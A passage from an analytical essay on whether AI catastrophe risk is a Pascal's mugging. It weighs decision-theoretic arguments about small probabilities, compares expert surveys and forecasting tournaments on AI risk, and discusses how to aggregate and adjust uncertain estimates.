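Limiting value avoids the devil's last trades, but it also rules out some excellent bets. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) compares saving 1,000 lives for certain with a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. If the world's total value is already close to the limit, the 10²⁷ lives add almost nothing, and saving the 1,000 can be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas add that the value of helping people here would then depend on how many happy creatures live in distant galaxies. They find a limit on badness even less plausible, since the thousandth year of suffering seems as bad as the first. For AI, a limit would mostly affect how much weight future generations get. It would affect the weight of people now alive only if it were so low that killing 8 billion of them counted as little worse than killing one billion.

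Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would instead round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake, because long shots pay off on average only over an enormous number of attempts and each of us has one short life. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for one's own welfare than for morality, because countless people make moral choices and some of their long shots will succeed. But if the probability is small enough, even an attempt on every planet in the universe would almost certainly not produce a single success.

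It is unclear where Monton's threshold should be and what should fall below it. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless ways, and if we describe each in enough detail, every one of them is too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a version that ignores only the very best and very worst results of an act, when their combined probability is below the threshold. But Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any rule for choosing which small probabilities to ignore leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. Kosonen finds that people who ignore small probabilities can also lose money for nothing.

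Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, is less troubled by this, since people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when the values become huge. This leaves open how huge they have to be. But a researcher can avoid that question if the probability of an AI catastrophe is far from the range where these puzzles arise.

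### Is the risk from AI that small?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is large enough to act on. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he points to a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and writes that such probabilities "are not Pascal's wager territory". The case for acting also doesn't depend on infinite losses, since a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive means 400 million expected deaths.

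Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that even a much lower figure would not make the argument Pascalian. He has heard people say that they put the risk at only one in 1,000, so they must be falling for Pascal's wager if they work on it. But society routinely guards against far smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners are nevertheless built to be able to fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of use or less, and people praise careful inspectors. Astronomers track asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing impact is somewhere between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis proposes one in a million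 as a conservative threshold above which nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascalian, though different reasoning may apply to a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁰.

A sceptic would be partly right to answer that flying and buildings are so safe because of all this effort, and that pilots and engineers are guarding against the much larger risk that would exist without it. But each precaution removes only a small part of the risk, and the asteroid figure doesn't depend on precautions. Lewis also accepts that some of these measures may cost more than they are worth. If so, the reason is that their benefits are too small once multiplied by their probabilities; a low probability alone would not be enough.

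Whether the 5% figure is trustworthy is a separate question. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* warns against mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism, and suggests that someone who is unsure about a claim should put its probability closer to 50%. That goes too far, because the mugger could use the same rule to make his claim seem likely. Still, anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe below one in a million needs a reason other than ignorance for such confidence.

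One commenter defended Matthews on different grounds. Matthews had used the example of a $1,000 donation, and the commenter thought that no one could distinguish its chance of saving humanity from any other minute probability on the evidence available. That could be true even if the risk to humanity were large.

### The chance of making a difference

Thornley developed this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a fair coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven or all to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin for heaven in exchange for your wallet. You say this sounds like Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. This is obviously a bad answer, because what matters is the probability that giving up your wallet would change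 the result, which is minute. Similarly, Bengio's 5% does not show that any particular person can do anything about the danger.

Barrett reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of small probabilities. Imagine speculative research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating a wonderful future. A rule that ignores an act's most extreme results when they are improbable enough will reject the research, as most people would. Now suppose there is already a 1% chance of an equally wonderful future whatever anyone does. The research would raise the total probability of such a future to slightly above 1%, which is too large to ignore, so the rule now recommends the research. Barrett therefore prefers to apply the threshold to the probability that an act makes an enormous difference.

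Thornley does not conclude that working on AI safety is a mugging. Almost anyone can reach a president or the head of a lab through about four acquaintances, so an individual's chance of making a difference is far higher than the chance the stranger offers. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, used purely illustrative assumptions to put one safety researcher's chance at 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, which is about sixty times Lewis's threshold.

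In the online discussion of Thornley's essay, one reply was that people who cite a high overall risk are often talking about governments, which clearly could change the outcome. Another was that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If enough people could certainly save the world by handing over their wallets, it would be absurd for all of them to refuse because no single wallet was likely to matter.

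### Adding to the risk

Small probabilities can add up, so Thornley's point may not excuse people who add to the danger, even if it excuses people who decline to reduce it. Suppose that 10,000 people work on a frontier system and each adds one in a million to the probability of extinction. Someone who ignored probabilities of that size would tell them all to carry on, although together they add about 1%. Lewis illustrates the same problem with crossing the road. On his rough figures, a British pedestrian who doesn't look both ways has about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury each time. A person who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and over 80 years of daily crossings would have about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. Lewis therefore takes a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. For a researcher,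 that might mean considering the risk from a whole career or a whole model instead of a week's work.

The arithmetic is the same for 10,000 safety researchers who each lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, but their effect is usually less certain than that of researchers who add to the risk. Unlike the wallet in Thornley's alley, which probably has no connection with the coin, safety research is connected with the danger, but it can fail, and labs can ignore it. Capabilities researchers have less reason to doubt that their work has an effect, since labs hire them to make systems more capable and test whether they succeed. The main doubts are whether more capable systems would cause a catastrophe, to which Bengio's 5% is directly relevant, and how much one person's advance matters when others are pursuing it too.

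The cases also differ morally, because the stranger in the alley asks for help, while the people a researcher may endanger could reasonably ask to be left alone. A duty not to endanger others does not seem to depend on expected value. Pascal had no right to accept a billion years of torture on everyone's behalf, even though Satan's offer has a very high expected value.

Such a duty cannot forbid every risk, however. Anyone who drives to work might kill somebody, so an absolute ban on endangering others would rule out driving. A theory based on duties therefore needs a threshold too, but rounding small risks down to zero would be a poor way to set it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who excludes a possibility altogether will not accept any bet on it. A researcher who excluded catastrophe this way would have no reason to spend even a minute on a safeguard.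 It makes more sense to treat the threshold as a limit on the risks we may impose without permission, and to expect researchers to take easy precautions against smaller risks too.

The duty may also be weaker than expected value suggests. A researcher who adds one in ten million to the probability of extinction causes 800 expected deaths, but each person on Earth bears an extra risk of only one in ten million. Lewis's figures imply a similar risk of serious injury each time a pedestrian makes an ordinary road crossing, and people tolerate that risk from strangers' cars every day. If the duty concerns what each person must bear, one such researcher may not have violated it. Ten thousand of them, however, expose everyone to a one-in-1,000 chance of death, which no driver may impose on a pedestrian for a quicker journey. The objection is then mainly to the project, and the individual's duty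 depends on what people owe when they take part in it.

A pilot who skips the briefing on engine failure will almost certainly land safely. Passengers have no duty to inspect the engines, but they could still complain about the skipped briefing because the pilot is the one exposing them to the danger. But nobody expects pilots to stop flying because of a one-in-a-million risk, and the passengers chose to board. Likewise, a researcher whose share of the danger is tiny can owe precautions without having to resign, unless the project as a whole imposes a risk that its members could not justify to the people exposed.

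## What experts estimate the risk to be

Whether AI developers can justify the risk they impose depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and several groups have asked experts to estimate that likelihood. Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts, from 37 countries, between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

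The experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they do now, and then assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. This category covers AI systems with skills such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, accidents or the system's own goals. They put the chance at 21.0% for the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and at about 17% for misaligned AI, which the study also listed as a separate risk. With precautions, the three estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%.

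These probabilities are high partly because the study's threshold of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss is far below extinction. Damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale also counted. The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Even $100 billion is only about five years of reported losses from cyber-enabled crime at the 2025 rate, though much of that crime may not involve AI. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of such losses that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% is a chance of mass death.

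The 95% interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but does not cover the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. We also can't add up the figures for the 24 risks, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

The experts in the study rated each group's responsibility from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. However, the rating combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm, so a high rating is weaker support for a moral duty than it first appears.

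### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take the survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 2,778 took part. They asked 1,321 of the participants for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the same figure Bengio cites for extinction-level harm, and the mean was 16.2%.

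The researchers randomly gave other participants one of two variants. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI raised it to 10%. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because every catastrophe of that kind is also one caused by advances in AI and so cannot be more probable. But the two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

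None of these questions was about extinction alone, but headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. On another question, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

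AI Impacts surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 found a median estimate of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. In 2019, other researchers put a similar question to authors from two of the same conferences and found a median of 2%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### The forecasting tournament

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included experts on AI or other dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and competed for prizes. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were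 left. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

Some of the gap probably came from different expectations about AI's progress. When the superforecasters had to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the extinction risk more than quadrupled. It still came to only about 1%, so they also seem to have doubted that such AI would kill everyone.

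*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the superforecasters and the experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall. This removes one argument for siding with the superforecasters, which rested on their forecasting record. It doesn't give the experts much support either, because someone can predict the next three years well and still be badly wrong about the rest of the century.

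### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel for the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. If AI progressed slowly and was only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

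The panel seems to consider the rapid scenario unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in the previous survey expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That would put the panel's overall estimate closer to 2% than to 10%. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed in May. A researcher who expects faster progress than the panel does should give more weight to the 10%.

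The main estimates measure quite different things:

| Source | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
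| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |

All the figures except the first are medians. Many of them differ because they cover disasters of different sizes or periods of different lengths, but that does not explain every difference. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. They thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance of one by then. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% over a slightly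 shorter period, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Their definition was broader in other ways, because it included damage to democracy and did not require a single event. Even so, the two panels probably disagree about the danger itself.

### What can distort the numbers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists may also be especially worried about the danger they study.

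AI Impacts tried harder to avoid this problem by paying participants and describing the topic in its invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Among participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%, so a few committed activists probably did not produce the result. But only 15% of the people contacted took part, and a modest difference between them and the rest could still change the median. In 2023, 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who did not take part would have done the same, the median for the whole group would be below 5%, though nearly half the field might still share the worry.

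Some panels consist largely of people who are already concerned about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which three-quarters of the forecasters gave outcomes as bad as extinction more than a 10% chance. It roughly describes the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The tournament had the same problem to a lesser extent, since about 42% of its experts had attended meetups of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

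*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an even more selective sample. Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after it. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. The main question came from the AI Impacts survey, but Kestin and Soares added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer before the talk was the middle range, 40–60%, which is also a natural choice for someone who has no idea what the risk is.

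The format of a question can have an even larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a survey in which people gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When people were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, who may be easier to sway than AI researchers, but the result raises the possibility that some people write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely".

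AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many participants also gave 10% or more, and those answers are unlikely to be careless ways of writing tiny numbers. Participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is good evidence that most participants did not mean one in a million, but weaker evidence that anyone could tell 5% from 1% or 10%. Asking for odds could also bias the answers, since a list of very rare events could lead people to give estimates that are too low.

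A forecast that depends on a scenario is only as clear as the scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal discussed an earlier question in which the institute's panel predicted how it would later judge events. The institute revised its report in response. A critic in the same discussion complained that the "slow" scenario already assumed a great deal of progress. If that is right, the 2% estimate is too high for a world in which AI stalls.

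Estimates can also depend on earlier ones. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven previous estimates, four of them exactly 5%, so the participants' answers were not fully independent of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models answered the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans. More expensive models gave higher estimates, but this does not show that their estimates are better informed. A researcher who asks several chatbots for a second opinion may get much the same average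 of human writing each time.

### How far informed people disagree

The human answers to the same question varied far more. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 forecasters and experts chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The study is too small to show how common either view is, but it shows that knowledgeable people can differ by a factor of more than 160.

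The surveys are good evidence against the common claims that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously and that experts agree the danger is great. A majority of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, but many gave it a very low probability, and most expected AI to do more good than harm.

Turning the answers into a single credence is much harder. A researcher who thought every participant in the AI Impacts survey equally likely to be right should use the mean of 16.2%, because high estimates count in an expected-value calculation even if few people hold them. The median of 5% gives those estimates much less influence. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, present the same difficulty. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which is the midpoint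 in terms of ratios, is about 1.5%. Only the geometric mean is below the 2% risk that Aaronson said he might accept.

Surveying ten times as many similar experts would narrow the interval around their average estimate by about two-thirds, but it would not settle how large the risk is, because they would still be judging machines that nobody has built.

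## How far to trust an uncertain risk claim

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would ask for evidence instead of preparing for the landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to ask for evidence when someone announces a 10% chance of extinction from AI.

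### The missing track record

Most risk estimates depend on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for an AI catastrophe, but none is much of a guide to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through these deaths would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only current technology.

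A tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves the forecaster's record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why even an excellent record proves little about an estimate of extinction risk. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If events of every probability are equally common, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

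None of this shows that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of justification falls on those who want to restrict AI. But they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that anyone who finds the forecasts unreliable cannot be confident of that prediction either.

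Another reader asked what precautions the estimates assume. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the risk from asteroids might be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking for them. It is hard even to say what a world without AI precautions would look like, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. If a low estimate assumes that somebody will do safety work, a researcher therefore can't use it as an excuse to skip that work.

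Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy. They believe a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A person can turn down a job at a frontier lab without forcing anyone to share a controversial belief. Taking the job may also mean acting on a controversial belief, that the risk is acceptable, and other people will bear the consequences if it is false.

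### What judgement can still provide

Bengio accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of future AI and its effects on society. He trusts the survey median of 5% "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, because experts' intuitions draw on a great deal of knowledge. He does not think the figure is enough to determine policy, but he thinks people can reason about the danger without a number. A superintelligence with dangerous goals could put humanity in serious trouble, and the simplest way for it to acquire such goals is for a person to supply them.

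The comparison with economists is generous, since they have seen many recessions and can check their forecasts. Bengio's second point is stronger. An engineer who finds a crack in a new type of bridge has no statistics on how often such bridges collapse, but still has a good reason to keep lorries off it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the real example of the engineers who, without large statistical trials to rely on, warned about the space shuttle Challenger before it broke apart in 1986. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using whatever imprecise and disputed judgements they have. But the engineers could examine earlier shuttle flights, so their evidence was better than anyone's about superintelligence.

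A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four of the six sides have a star. Lohn calls the share that the evidence supports (1/6) Belief and the share that it leaves possible (4/6) Plausibility. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

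In Lohn's example, one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%. Both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the first group has strong evidence against it and the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn calculates probability from the ratio of evidence for to evidence against, so the second group's 0.05% for and 0.15% against gives 25%, even though the remaining 99.8% is ignorance. Lohn suggests asking anyone who offers a probability how strong the evidence is on each side. That is useful, but someone who has to bet on a die roll needs more than a range from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

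### Averaging over rival views

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a sceptic who says the risk is zero and 10% confident in someone who says it is 10%. The researcher's own credence should then be

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

The sceptic has already put the risk at zero, so they can't bring this figure down any further. To get the risk down to one in a million, the researcher would need to be 99.999% confident that the sceptic is right. That is very sure to be about anyone's view of a technology that does not exist yet.

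In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to emphasise that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. The researcher in the example could similarly point out that the risk is most probably zero. But if nine of ten revolvers are empty and the tenth has a bullet in one of its ten chambers, a revolver picked at random is probably empty and still has a 1% chance of firing. The 1% is the figure to consider before pointing it at someone.

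The method also works for arguments with several steps. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks experts for four probabilities: that people will know how to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years (A), that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (B), that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences will protect us if either happens (D). The risk is

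P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If the four answers are 50%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the risk comes to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. Bengio would calculate the product for many sets of values and then average the results. The order matters because averaging the factors first can give a very different answer. Suppose an optimist puts each of the three factors at 10% and a pessimist puts each at 90%. Their overall estimates are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. Averaging first would put each factor at 50% and the risk at only 12.5%. That would be a mistake for someone who thinks that one of the two is right, because neither of them puts any factor at 50%.

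Averaging can also go wrong if it gives weight to views with no support, such as the claims of Pascal's mugger, or if it leaves out the benefits. Another problem is that the experts' evidence may not be independent. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If they have independent evidence for catastrophe and none against it, their combined support for catastrophe is 32%. If they are also 85% and 80% confident that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule for combining independent evidence puts the chance of catastrophe at only 4.2%. If they have just read the same articles, the answer should fall between 15% and 20%.

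### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate often comes with an impressive calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

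The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report argues that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, so the total risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues use a risk of one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million. In both cases, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

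Such mistakes are common enough that a rate of one in 1,000 looks optimistic. One statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite implies that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The theory or the model can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

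The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone. If the argument has a 60% chance of being sound and the risk is 2% otherwise, the total risk is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 2%, or about 58%. The formula also raises estimates of zero. Suppose someone argues that there is no risk because AI systems can never have dangerous goals. If that argument has a 5% chance of being wrong and the risk is 10% if it is, the total risk is 0.5%. A small chance of error usually makes little difference to an estimate of a few per cent, so the formula is most useful against people who are nearly certain.

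Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though any argument that an action is safe could be flawed. For example, nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the risks cancel out. The risks of AI don't cancel so neatly, because there are plausible mechanisms for both disaster and rescue. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if it had a 90% chance of being mistaken, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would raise the report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

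A second argument for safety helps if it could still hold if the first were wrong. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two arguments for an AI system's safety may not be independent if both assume that the system will behave the same way after release as it does in tests.

The hardest number to find is the risk if the argument is flawed, and the argument's own calculations can't supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts that allow for such flaws must be partly guesswork. That seems true, but leaving this risk out amounts to guessing that it is zero.

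### Shrinking weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy for the opposite problem, in which a rough estimate looks enormous. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's total. Three perfect reviews would then give a beer 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would give it 4.70.

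Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in a similar way. They should start from a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and let the estimate move them only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, who later became the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of its spread), and the estimate x has a typical error of e. The adjusted estimate is

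(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

If m is 0, s is 1 and x is 10, an error of 0.5 gives an adjusted estimate of 8. An error of 1 gives 5, and an error of 10 gives about 0.1. For Pascal's mugger, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the claim itself. A promise worth X then has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), so a more extravagant promise gives less reason to hand over the wallet. A promise of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001.

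This gives a sensible answer to the mugger, but the conclusion depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. With the prior in Karnofsky's example, a true value of 10 is more than 10²¹ times less likely than a value of 0. Someone with this prior would have to dismiss almost any evidence of an extraordinary effect. A prior that allows for rare but very large effects shrinks high estimates much less. The adjustment also fails if the estimate already includes a prior. An AI researcher who answers "5%" on a survey has presumably considered how seldom predictions of doom come true, so shrinking the answer for that reason would count the same doubt twice.

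The method can also mislead people who apply it to only one side of a decision. A prior centred on zero makes sense for a new charity, because most attempts to do good achieve little. But a researcher who uses such a prior to shrink the estimated danger of superintelligence must also shrink the estimated benefits, because Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for life expectancy is at least as speculative as the risk of extinction. If both shrink in the same proportion, the break-even probability does not change.

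Karnofsky's general warning is still useful, especially to anyone who has picked the worst of many alarming claims. Coverage Critic (2019) connects it with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of many rough estimates to be too high. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula and thought that people could rarely calculate the adjustment explicitly. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and gives less weight to the shakier of two estimates even after both have been adjusted to 50%. That is reasonable if better evidence is coming and the decision can wait, but if the decision has to be made today, it is hard to see why a 50% chance of disaster should matter less because the original estimate was shakier.

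### Should we distrust clever arguments?

Some people would rather not do these calculations, because they distrust the arguments behind them. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski described visitors in strange robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their arguments have convinced you completely. You can take what Cegłowski calls the inside view and judge the arguments on their merits, or you can take the outside view, notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult.

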